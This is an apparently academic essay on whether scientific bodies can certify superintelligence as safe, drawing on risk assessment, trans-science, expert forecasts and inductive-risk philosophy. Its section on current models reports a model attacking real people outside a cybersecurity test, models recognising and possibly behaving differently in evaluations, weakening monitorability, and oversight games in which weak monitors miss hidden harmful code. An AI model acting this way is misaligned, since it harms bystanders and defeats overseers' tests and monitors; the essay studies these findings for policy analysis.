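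Scher and colleagues use the absolute sense when they propose halting development until it can proceed "without these risks". Elsewhere they propose waiting until people have "mitigated" the catastrophic risks, which allows some risk to remain. They also compare superintelligence with the nuclear industry, saying that society takes strict precautions there against dangers hundreds of times less likely than 10%. The comparison makes sense only if they have a tolerable level of risk in mind, but they do not name one.

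### A narrow and a broad reading

Who would set the acceptable level of risk depends on how the statement's two conditions relate. On a narrow reading, scientists report the size of the risk, and the public accepts or refuses it through the second condition, "strong public buy-in". On a broad reading, scientists also judge whether the risk is acceptable, and the public can still refuse for any reason.

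The broad reading fits the wording better. The scientists must agree that development will be done "safely", and if Lowrance was right, they cannot agree on that without judging the risk acceptable. The narrow reading also sets no limit on how high the risk can be. If every expert agreed that superintelligence had a 30% chance of killing everyone, there would be a broad scientific consensus about the risk, but not the one the signatories wanted.

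The narrow reading is more plausible as a division of labor. Fischhoff (1994) argues in *Acceptable Risk* that a technology's risks should be judged together with its benefits, and that decisions about what is acceptable should consider the views of everyone who may be exposed, which for superintelligence means everyone alive. A committee of scientists could consult the public, but understanding the technology would hardly entitle it to accept a risk on the public's behalf. A legislature or treaty could also easily set the missing pass mark beforehand.

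The narrow reading assumes that scientists can report a risk without making policy. Budish (2021), in *AI's Risky Business*, traces the strict form of this assumption to the beliefs that scientists can quantify almost every risk and that they can do so apart from politics. For example, he describes how a World Trade Organization panel ruled against a European ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. The panel reasoned that risk assessment is "not a policy exercise involving social value judgments", but its decision was vacated on appeal. Budish thinks both beliefs are especially doubtful for AI and favors a more qualitative approach that includes the people affected. His criticism is a reason to doubt that an academy's estimate is free of values, but it does not imply that scientists have a special right to decide what others should accept.

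### Two chosen numbers

Suppose an academy committee reports, "We are 95% confident that the chance of catastrophe is below one in a million." Somebody had to choose both numbers in that sentence, though it sounds like a measurement. One in a million is the acceptable level, the highest chance of catastrophe that people will tolerate in return for the benefits. The 95% is the standard of proof, how sure the committee must be before it says the risk is below that level.

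Changing either the accepted chance or the required confidence can reverse the verdict. Suppose the evidence leaves the committee 80% confident that the chance is below one in a million and 95% confident that it is below one in 10,000. A government that requires one in a million with 95% confidence has to keep the ban. With the same evidence, it could lift the ban if it required only 80% confidence, or if it kept the 95% requirement and accepted a chance of one in 10,000.

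If the committee is 95% confident that the chance of catastrophe is at most one in a million, it allows a 5% chance that the true figure is higher, and it matters how much higher. Suppose the true figure would then be one in ten. The overall chance of catastrophe is about 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, or one in 200, which is 5,000 times the figure in the committee's sentence. When the calculated risk is tiny, most of the danger may come from the possibility that the calculation is wrong, which is the problem Hansson's lifeboats guard against.

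The benzene ruling also settled how much proof was needed and who had to provide it. OSHA, which wanted the restriction, had to show that it was "at least more likely than not" that benzene posed a significant risk, so the standard of proof was just over 50%. Unclear evidence would have left the old limit in place, whereas under the Statement on Superintelligence it would leave the ban in place. The Statement is closer to American pesticide law, which Stevens mentioned as an exception because it makes manufacturers show that their products are still safe.

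### The argument against an academy ruling

These definitions lead to a short argument that an academy cannot make the ruling:

1. To say that superintelligence is "safe enough" is to say that its risks are acceptable.
2. Whether risks are acceptable depends on values as well as facts.
3. A national academy has authority only on questions of fact.

Therefore, an academy cannot rule that superintelligence is safe enough.

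The first premise would fail if "safe enough" had a purely factual meaning, but it is fairly secure. The absolute sense is purely factual, but it makes the ban permanent. Defining safety as a low probability of harm and leaving benefits out, as the objection about the dying patient suggests, still requires a threshold for "low". *Whitman* shows that choosing a threshold remains a judgment of degree even when the law excludes costs.

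The second premise would lose its force if all reasonable values led to the same answer. Stevens thought some risks were plainly acceptable and others plainly unacceptable. If an academy found that superintelligence had an even chance of killing everyone, it could call that unsafe without taking sides in any serious dispute. A ruling that superintelligence is safe enough would be harder to defend this way. A one-in-a-billion chance of human extinction gives each person the same odds of dying as Stevens's glass of water, but everyone would die together and there would be no later generations. Reasonable people could disagree about how much worse that makes it.

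A philosopher might also reply that there are objective truths about value, so acceptability is a kind of fact. Even then, it isn't obvious that scientists elected for their work in chemistry or computing would know those truths.

The third premise is the easiest to dispute. It would fail if academies had relevant expertise in ethics, or if a legislature gave them the power to decide. Congress can delegate such judgments, as *Whitman* confirms, but in that case it had delegated them to a government agency. Stevens argued in a separate opinion that the power to make such rules should be called legislative, whoever holds it. By that reasoning, an academy that set the acceptable level of risk would be doing a legislature's work, and someone would have to justify giving it that role.

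The conclusion is also slightly stronger than the premises support. An eye doctor can certify that a driver sees well enough for the road without deciding how well drivers ought to see, because the law has already set the standard. Similarly, an academy could compare its risk estimate with an acceptable level of risk and a standard of proof that a legislature had chosen. The argument shows only that an academy cannot set that level or that standard on its own authority.

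## How far science can estimate the chance of catastrophe

If a legislature set an acceptable level of risk, an academy would still need an estimate to compare with it. How accurate the estimate has to be depends on that level. If the limit were one in a million, superintelligence would fail even on Ball's estimate of a 0.01% chance of a deadly AI takeover, which is a hundred times higher than the limit, as well as on Tegmark's estimate of 90%. If the limit were 1%, superintelligence would pass on Ball's estimate and fail on Tegmark's, so an academy would have to find out who was closer to the truth.

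### The four steps applied to superintelligence

Hazard identification, the first of the Red Book's four steps, applies best to AI. Assessors would ask whether an AI system can cause a catastrophe and how, such as by escaping its operators' control or helping someone make a biological weapon. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident during a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had no part in the test. The incident shows that a current model can do serious unauthorized things, much as a rat study shows that a chemical can cause tumors in rats. The comparison is limited because toxicologists can test the chemical they are worried about, whereas nobody has a superintelligence to test.

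In dose-response assessment, capability would take the place of dose, and assessors would estimate how the chance of losing control changes as systems become more capable. Toxicologists extrapolate down from high doses toward zero, but AI assessors would have to extrapolate up, because researchers can test only systems weaker than superintelligence. The risk might rise sharply beyond the most capable system tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that a model's capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". The risk might also fall for a while, if more capable systems understand their instructions better or help researchers find flaws.

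Exposure would cover how many copies of a system are running, what they can reach and what safeguards surround them. Regulators could reduce it, as a factory ventilates a workshop to reduce workers' exposure to a solvent. But unlike a solvent, a system that escaped control might increase exposure on its own by copying itself or gaining access to more computers. Exposure would also depend on other developers. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that even a perfectly safe system would rest on ideas that other people could use to build less safe ones.

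Conventional risk assessment fits superintelligence least well at the risk characterization step. Epidemiologists can sometimes check an estimate of extra cancers by counting cases years later. For superintelligence, assessors would estimate the chance of a single event that might affect everyone at once. If a committee estimated a 1% chance and no catastrophe followed, that would be little evidence that the estimate was right, because there would probably have been no catastrophe even if the true chance had been 0.01% or 20%.

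### Weinberg's trans-science

Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, called questions like this "trans-scientific" in his essay *Science and Trans-Science* (1972). They sound like questions of fact and can be put to science, but science cannot answer them. One of his examples was the genetic effect of very low doses of radiation. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems should raise the mutation rate in mice by half a percent, and researchers would need about 8 billion mice to detect that increase with 95% confidence.

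Weinberg's other well-known example, a catastrophic accident at a nuclear reactor, is a closer analogy to superintelligence. Measuring such a small probability directly might require running a thousand reactors for ten thousand years. Engineers can instead estimate how often each valve or pump fails and combine the figures, but Weinberg distrusted the totals because nobody could prove that the engineers had thought of every way a reactor could fail. Someone assessing superintelligence would have no failure rates for the parts, and would have to list the options of a system that is, by definition, better than people at finding them.

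Even a long record of success would be weak evidence that a risk is very small. If a method of control worked in all of n independent trials, assessors could be 95% confident that its failure rate was below about 3/n. To show that the rate was below one in a million, they would need about 3 million trials without a failure, all closely resembling the real situation. But a single clear failure can show that a method does not work. Scientists are therefore much better placed to find that superintelligence is dangerous than to find that the danger is tiny.

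In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) is more hopeful about what the science could achieve, though not about its present state. Cotra, who has worked on investigations for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calls the science of losing control of AI "nascent" and says it has no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control. But she regards this as an open scientific problem and wants companies and outside investigators to produce and publish far more evidence.

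Cotra's and Weinberg's positions are compatible if they apply to different questions. Researchers can use ordinary science, though with difficulty, to find out whether a model behaves differently when it detects signs that it is being tested, or how often a monitoring program misses a forbidden action. The total probability that superintelligence causes a catastrophe is trans-scientific for now, at least if the estimate has to distinguish one in a thousand from one in a million. A good theory of how AI systems form goals might change that, just as knowing how a toxic chemical causes harm helps researchers estimate its risk.

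### What experts estimate

When researchers cannot measure a probability, they often ask experts for one. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. A different, randomly chosen group gave a median of 10% when asked about the same outcome arising because humans could not control AI. This narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one, so many of these answers were probably rough impressions that shifted with the wording.

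Longer deliberation has not produced agreement. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which participants spent months exchanging arguments about threats to humanity. The median AI expert ended with a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median among superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, was 0.38%. When the institute checked the short-term questions in 2025, it found that both groups had underestimated AI. On average, superforecasters gave a 9.7% probability to the results that AI later achieved on four benchmarks, and the experts gave 24.6%. But participants who did better on short-term questions did not have noticeably different views about extinction, so the check was no reason to prefer either group's long-term figure.

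In the newest survey, from November 2026, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). In the Red Book's terms, that is an opinion about risk management rather than risk assessment, since someone could hold it whether they put the danger at 1% or 50%.

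Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). Paul Christiano, a pioneer of AI safety research, sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, as reported by Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. Both men know the technology well, but an academy could not treat such statements as a sample of expert opinion. They made news because they were alarming, and a researcher who thought the risk negligible would have attracted less attention.

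### The record of AI forecasts

Experts' forecasts of AI progress are easier to check than their forecasts of catastrophe. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

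Todd predicted faster progress than most but still underestimated it. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person three hours. AI passed that mark in April. The largest error was in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. It had done so by the fall of 2026.

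A few forecasts instead overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, depicted superintelligence arriving in 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised the figure to 75%.

Todd's comparison covers a short period, and his cases are not independent, since one unexpectedly good training method could push progress past many forecasts at once. The comparison also provides evidence about capability, not harm. The same forecasters had mostly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and Todd thinks they were right. So an academy should distrust confident claims that superintelligence is decades away, but it cannot conclude that experts who underestimated progress in mathematics have underestimated the chance of catastrophe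 by a similar amount.

### Evidence from current models

Companies, in their own risk reports, argue instead from tests of particular models. Anthropic judged in its August 2026 report that there was a "low" risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which an AI system acts on aims its developers did not intend. It argued, among other things, that its models probably lack strong hidden abilities and are "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects their behavior everywhere and that testers have missed. It supported the second claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models badly, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behavior.

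Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk.

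METR's reason for agreeing matters more to an academy than the agreement. A current model can be safe because its capabilities are limited, but a superintelligence would by definition not have those limits. If most of the reassurance about today's systems comes from what they cannot do, very little of it applies to a superintelligence.

A second METR review, from November, concerned the danger that AI will speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had much fuller access this time, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative,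 to avoid helping competitors. An academy committee might see such evidence under similar terms, but then other scientists could not check the committee's conclusions.

These ratings also come in words. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reports that Anthropic had called a similar risk from older models "very low but not negligible". Readers can tell that "low" is worse than "very low", but not whether either is above or below a limit of one in 10,000.

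Another weakness of tests of current models is that the models may recognize them. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in AISI's pre-release tests, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation in 96% of cases. Considering this may not change how a model behaves, but good behavior in such a test is weaker evidence than it looks, because a badly motivated model that suspected a test would also have a reason to behave well.

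Anthropic has tried to measure whether its models' suspicion that they are being tested affects what they do. Investigators examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 during automated tests, and a judge scored how closely any signs that the model was treating the situation as a test were connected to its choices. In 43% of the test transcripts, such signs were connected to a concrete choice, up from 32% for the earlier Claude Opus 5 (Cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). Cheema objects that Anthropic has hardly estimated how the model's behavior changed, or even whether it became better or worse. Without that estimate, assessors cannot correct for the effect.

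Monitoring models in use could make up for some of the weakness of tests. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's finding, that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehavior are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

### Inference options for superintelligence

Assessors who turned this evidence into an estimate would face the same kind of gaps as the Red Book's cancer assessors, and would have to choose among inference options to fill them. For example, when a model may have recognized that it was being tested, they could take the results at face value, discard them or try to adjust them.

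Bad behavior in a suspected test raises a similar problem, since a model might attack a target only because it believes the target is simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues examined this possibility by replaying the Mythos 5 incident in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the exercise, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A cautious assessor could therefore give full weight to bad behavior and little to good behavior, much as the Red Book's cautious assessor counted benign tumors as evidence of cancer.

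Assessors must also decide how far results on current AI models apply to much stronger ones. They could assume that dangerous tendencies change gradually with capability, so that today's trends are informative, or allow for a sudden change. Current data fit both assumptions, just as several dose-response models fitted the same rat data. Their predictions differ only at levels of capability that nobody has tested.

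The estimate may depend most on the choice of past cases. An assessor might compare superintelligence with earlier technologies, none of which has wiped out humanity. A rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the chance of an event that has never happened in n trials as 1/(n + 2). This gives about 1% if the assessor counts 100 major technologies, and about 0.01% if the assessor counts 10,000 inventions. No experiment shows which count is right, and the record is biased because nobody would be alive to compile one that included human extinction. Another assessor might compare superintelligence with the arrival of humans, which went badly for many less intelligent species, and reach a far higher figure.

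Nielsen's essay gives cases on both sides. He recalls that the disasters many people expected from overpopulation in the 1970s and 1980s mostly did not happen, and that people often solve large problems in ways few had foreseen. But he also thinks the world has so far only narrowly avoided a large-scale nuclear war.

Some assessors avoid past cases by dividing the path to catastrophe into steps. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did so in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which considers the period up to 2070. He gave a 65% chance that powerful AI agents would become feasible, 80% that people would have strong incentives to build them, 40% that safe ones would be much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones, 65% that some would then seek power in very harmful ways, 40% that this would end in humanity losing power permanently, and 95% that such a loss would be an existential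 catastrophe. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so he could multiply them:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

The result is about 5%, though Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. The method lets critics see where they disagree. Replacing both 40% figures with 80%, for example, would raise the total to about 20%. But the inputs are one person's judgments, and the product leaves out any route to catastrophe that does not pass through all six steps.

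### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Suppose that a committee settled all these choices and calculated a very small risk. The calculation might contain a mistake, which is the possibility Hansson's shipbuilder should have guarded against with lifeboats. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to include it. A report gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the report's own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

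P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The total risk is the sum of two parts. The first is the risk if the argument is sound, multiplied by the chance that it is sound. The second is the risk if the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance that it is flawed. In the paper's example, the report puts the risk at one in a billion, its argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk is 1 in 1,000 if it is. The first part is then almost exactly one in a billion, and the second is one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

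A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is probably an underestimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get between 1% and 2% of drug doses wrong, although the calculations are simple and lives depend on them. Roughly 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly small ones.

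They also identify three ways an argument can fail: its background theory may be inadequate, its model may represent the situation badly, or its arithmetic may contain a mistake. For superintelligence, the theory might be an account of how training shapes a system's goals, and the model might assume that tests resemble real use. If a committee had 99% confidence in each of the three, the chance that all were sound would be 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 97%. With a 3% chance of a flaw and a 1-in-1,000 risk of catastrophe if there is one, the total risk could not be much below 30 in a million, however small the calculated figure.

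Ord and colleagues answer the objection that a possible flaw in a report's argument makes its risk estimate less certain but not higher, since the true risk could be even lower than the estimate. They reply that this would be right for a middling estimate. But when a report puts the risk at one in a billion, almost any estimate made without its argument will be higher, so allowing for a flaw raises the overall estimate. The same reasoning would lower an extremely high estimate.

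The other objection is that no argument is certain, so nobody could establish that a risk is tiny. They reply that a second, independent argument helps. If two arguments each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws were unrelated, the chance that both were flawed would be 1 in a million. In the example above, the total would fall to about 2 in a billion.

Independent safety arguments would be hard to find for superintelligence. Two arguments might look different but both assume that models behave the same way in use as in tests, and both would fail if that assumption were false. Superintelligence also lacks a natural record like the one available to the physicists who assessed the Large Hadron Collider. Besides their theory of what the machine would produce, they could point out that cosmic rays had been striking the Earth and other bodies at higher energies for billions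 of years without destroying them.

The formula also needs a figure for the risk if the safety argument is wrong. For superintelligence, many experts would put that well above 1 in 1,000. If it were 10%, the committee could report a total risk below one in a million only if the chance of a flaw in its argument was below 1 in 100,000. Such confidence seems hard to justify in a field that Cotra calls nascent. An academy could more plausibly defend a claim that the risk was below 1%, though even that would require the chance of a flaw to be below one in ten.

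### Disputes over asking for a probability

Tegmark nevertheless called on companies in 2025 to calculate, before building a superintelligence, the probability that they would lose control of it. He argued that it was not enough for a company to feel good about its system. He named this probability the "Compton constant" after Arthur Compton, the physicist who reportedly set a limit on a comparable danger before the first atomic bomb test.

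*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Joshua Engels, Tegmark and two colleagues, shows what part of such a calculation might look like. They had weaker AI models oversee stronger ones in four games, including a debate and a search for harmful code hidden in a program. They measured strength with Elo ratings, as in chess, where a player with a 400-point lead should score about 91% of the available points. When the stronger model had a 400-point lead, they estimated that oversight would succeed about 52% of the time in the debate game and between 9% and 14% of the time in the other three.

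These figures are evidence that one method of control gets worse as the gap widens. To turn them into a probability of losing control of a real system, someone has to assume that the games resemble it and that operators have no other defenses. The formula for flawed arguments applies to alarming results too. Suppose a calculation gives a 90% chance of losing control, but there is an even chance that the calculation is flawed, in which case the risk is 10%. The total is then 50%, which is far below the calculated figure but still extremely dangerous.

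Nielsen takes the danger seriously but thinks it is a mistake to ask for a "probability of doom," because what happens depends on choices that people have yet to make. He became frustrated when people at AI companies talked about the probability as if their own decisions could not change it. An academy could meet much of this objection by giving a separate probability for each policy, as a surgeon gives a patient the odds with and without an operation. The academies' 2009 report on risk assessment recommended comparing options this way. But each probability would still depend on how companies and governments behaved under the policy, and publishing it could change their behavior. A reassuring estimate might lead a company to take less care, which would make the estimate too low.

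Nielsen also doubts that anyone will find a conclusive argument for or against the danger. He contrasts AI with relativity, where evidence quickly forced physicists to accept that moving clocks run slow, even though the idea seemed absurd. AI experts rarely change their minds about the size of the danger, and he attributes this to weak evidence on both sides, which leaves people to follow their intuitions and their friends. If he is right, an academy's estimate might depend heavily on whom it appointed. Publishing the range of members' estimates and the assumptions behind them would be more honest than publishing a single agreed number.

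METR's review gives some support to Ball's view that nobody can learn whether superintelligence is safe without building much of it. The best evidence about current models came from studying those models, and much of that evidence would not apply to a superintelligence. The oversight games show that researchers can learn something without building one, by using a weak model to stand in for people and a stronger model to stand in for a superintelligence. A ban that allowed such experiments would not stop all progress on the question, though Ball is probably right that the experiments could not settle it. Building in stages would narrow the gap between the tested systems and a superintelligence, but nobody could test whether they could control a system capable of overpowering its operators until such a system existed.

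## Value judgments inside a scientific finding

Even if a legislature set the acceptable level of risk, an academy's claim that the risk was below that level might still be false. Philosophers call the chance of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Many of them think that dealing with it properly requires scientists to consider how much harm an error would do.

### Rudner's argument

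The philosopher Richard Rudner gave the best-known version of this argument in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Others had pointed out that scientists rely on values when they choose what to study, and that they are human beings with prejudices. Rudner thought those arguments were weak, because an opponent could answer that choosing a topic comes before the science and that prejudice is a failure to do it well. He wanted to show that value judgments belong to the scientific method itself. His argument has three premises:

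1. Scientists, in their work as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong the evidence must be depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.

Therefore, scientists make value judgments in their work as scientists.

The second premise is easy to accept for AI. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) notes that a developer who infers overall safety from test results cannot guarantee how the system will behave in the future. In one example, a developer concludes that an updated language model is safe because it does at least as well on safety benchmarks as earlier versions that people have used safely for over a year. That inference may be reasonable, but the new model could still do something the earlier versions never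 did.

Rudner supported the third premise by comparing a drug with a batch of belt buckles. People would want far more confidence before accepting that the drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than before accepting that the buckles are sound. He also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had demanded for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they had not demanded a higher one.

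Scientists often follow a convention instead of weighing the harm an error could do. Many treat a result as real if it passes a statistical test at the 5% level. When there is no real effect, such a test wrongly reports one about one time in twenty. Rudner quoted a statistics textbook that listed the three usual levels and added that there was "nothing sacred about these three values". A scientist who adopts the usual level still accepts its error rate, even if no one has asked whether that rate suits the case.

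Carl Hempel, who coined the term "inductive risk", also held that a value judgment cannot count as evidence for or against a hypothesis, as the philosopher Heather Douglas recounts in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). The horror of human extinction is therefore a reason to demand stronger evidence before calling superintelligence safe, but not a reason to believe that superintelligence would cause extinction.

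### How sure an academy would have to be

Decision theory can turn Rudner's third premise into a rule. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, imagines a skater who thinks the ice on a lake is four times as likely to hold as to break. If a soaking would be as bad as an afternoon of skating would be good, the skater should go out on the ice. If it would be five times as bad, they should stay off, even though the ice is just as likely to hold.

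An academy can reason in the same way. Let p be the probability that superintelligence is safe, in the sense that the risk of catastrophe is below the acceptable level. Let C be the cost of declaring it safe when it is not, and D the cost of withholding the declaration when it is safe. If the academy declares superintelligence safe, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C. If it withholds the declaration, the expected cost is p × D. Declaring is better when:

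(1 − p) × C < p × D

Adding p × C to both sides gives C < p × (C + D), so the academy should declare superintelligence safe only if:

p > C/(C + D)

Only the ratio of C to D matters. Nobody has to put a price on human extinction, but somebody has to say how many times worse one mistake is than the other. Suppose the evidence makes it 97% probable that superintelligence is safe:

| Cost of wrongly declaring safety (C), compared with wrongly withholding (D) | Probability the academy needs | Ruling when p is 97% |
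|---|---|---|
| Equal | Above 50% | Declare it safe |
| 9 times as high | Above 90% | Declare it safe |
| 99 times as high | Above 99% | Withhold |
| 999 times as high | Above 99.9% | Withhold |

If a committee is 97% sure that superintelligence is safe, its ruling changes when wrongly declaring it safe is about 32 times as bad as wrongly declaring it unsafe. A member who put that ratio at 20 would vote to declare superintelligence safe, and one who put it at 50 would vote against, even if they agreed on every fact. The Supreme Court's "more likely than not" standard in the benzene case suits two mistakes that are equally bad.

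The remaining 3% is the chance that the risk is above the acceptable level, whether slightly or enormously, so C is the average harm across those cases. D depends on how long a mistake would last. An academy that wrongly withheld its declaration could look again two years later, so D may be only the harm from a delay. Someone who expects superintelligence to cure many diseases might still think that harm very large. Someone who cares greatly about future generations might put C at a million times D, and then p would have to exceed 99.9999%, which is more confidence than any safety argument in so young a field could justify.

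The rule also assumes that the academy should minimize expected loss. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed a more cautious approach, called minimax, for cases in which nobody can assign probabilities to the hypotheses. Roughly, it means choosing the option whose worst case is least bad. An academy that used minimax and considered extinction the worst outcome would never declare superintelligence safe. Jeffrey objected that using minimax means treating nature as an enemy that picks whatever hurts people most. He conceded that extreme caution sometimes makes sense, but said nobody had worked out when.

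### Can scientists just report probabilities?

Jeffrey agreed that people who accept a hypothesis have to weigh the consequences, but he concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. In his view, they should say how probable each hypothesis is and leave the decision to whoever has to act.

His example was a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of active virus. A physician wants to give it to children, and a veterinarian wants to give it to pet monkeys. The same probability might be high enough for the monkeys but too low for the children, so a scientist who only accepts or rejects the hypothesis will give one of them the wrong answer. Using the physician's stricter standard for both would still be wrong for the veterinarian. If the scientist reports the probability instead, each of them can decide whether it is high enough.

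A declaration about superintelligence could also have several uses. A government deciding whether to permit one closely supervised experiment might tolerate more doubt than a government deciding whether to let every company go ahead. But Jeffrey's example applies less well if the declaration has only one legal effect. He noted that in industrial quality control, the context usually makes clear what people will do with the goods. Similarly, if an academy's ruling automatically lifted a ban, its members would know which action they were approving.

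Rudner had anticipated the proposal that scientists should report only probabilities. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 97% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 97%, and must have decided that the evidence for it was strong enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. Douglas thinks this leads to an endless series of probabilities about probabilities, while *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* argues that it probably does not.

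Jeffrey seems to be right about belief, since people can be fairly confident that it will rain without first deciding how confident they are. But an academy has to publish something, and a committee that prints "97%" must have decided that the figure is good enough for a government to use. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, similarly strengthens Rudner's reply by distinguishing private from public decisions.

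Isaac Levi, another philosopher who objected to Rudner, thought scientists do accept hypotheses, but by standards internal to science, such as the wish to avoid error while still learning something. He argued that Rudner had confused deciding what to believe with deciding what to do, and that only the second requires ethics. *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* gives the example of the Higgs boson, where physicists had to consider practical matters but not ethical ones when they decided to believe in the particle. The philosopher Torsten Wilholt replies that Levi exaggerates how pure such decisions are.

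Levi's distinction works well for the Higgs boson, because a mistake would have hurt hardly anyone. It would help less if an academy's declaration lifted a ban, since making the declaration would be an action as well as a statement of belief. A committee member might believe that superintelligence is safe and still vote against saying so, just as people who believe their house will not burn down still insure it.

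### Choices before the final verdict

Douglas argued that scientists take inductive risks long before they reach a conclusion, beginning with the choice of method. If toxicologists use a strict statistical test, they raise fewer false alarms about harmless chemicals but miss more harmful ones. A looser test has the opposite effect. Only a better experiment reduces both kinds of error, but experiments can be expensive. A two-year cancer study of 200 rats cost about $3 million.

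Scientists then have to describe what they observed. Douglas's main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxins, a group of toxic industrial pollutants. Pathologists examined the same slides of the rats' livers again in 1980 for the EPA and in 1990 for the paper industry, and each examination produced a different tumor count. The seven pathologists in 1990 used new criteria that were supposed to make the slides easier to classify, but they still disagreed, so they voted and reported a "consensus" whenever at least four of the seven agreed. Maine relaxed its regulation after their review.

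Counting the borderline growths as cancer, like counting benign tumors, makes a chemical look more dangerous. Hiding the dose from the pathologists would normally reduce bias, but here it could not fully work because most of the borderline growths were in livers that the higher doses had visibly poisoned. The pathologists could tell which way their mistakes would push the result. Douglas concluded that they should have considered whether too much regulation or too little would be worse.

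Researchers who test AI systems face similar borderline cases. They may have to decide from a transcript whether a model deceived its user or made an honest mistake. *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* suggests reporting upper and lower bounds to avoid taking sides. If researchers review 1,000 transcripts and find 4 clear cases of deception and 20 doubtful ones, they can report a rate between 0.4% and 2.4% without deciding which error would be worse.

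Bounds work well for a few choices that everyone can see. They work less well for a whole assessment of superintelligence, which might involve hundreds of choices. If the committee combined the most favorable option at every step, and then the least favorable, its final range might run from almost no risk to near certainty of harm. To narrow this range, it would have to exclude some combinations as too unlikely, and those judgments could also be wrong.

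### Hedged findings

*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz 2013) argues that scientists can avoid ethical judgments by stating their uncertainty in full. They can give a range, report what follows from each plausible model, or say only that a harm is possible, rather than choose between "dioxins cause cancer" and "dioxins do not cause cancer". Betz thinks scientists can keep weakening a claim until it is as secure as "coal burns". In the extreme case, they can admit that they do not know what a policy would do.

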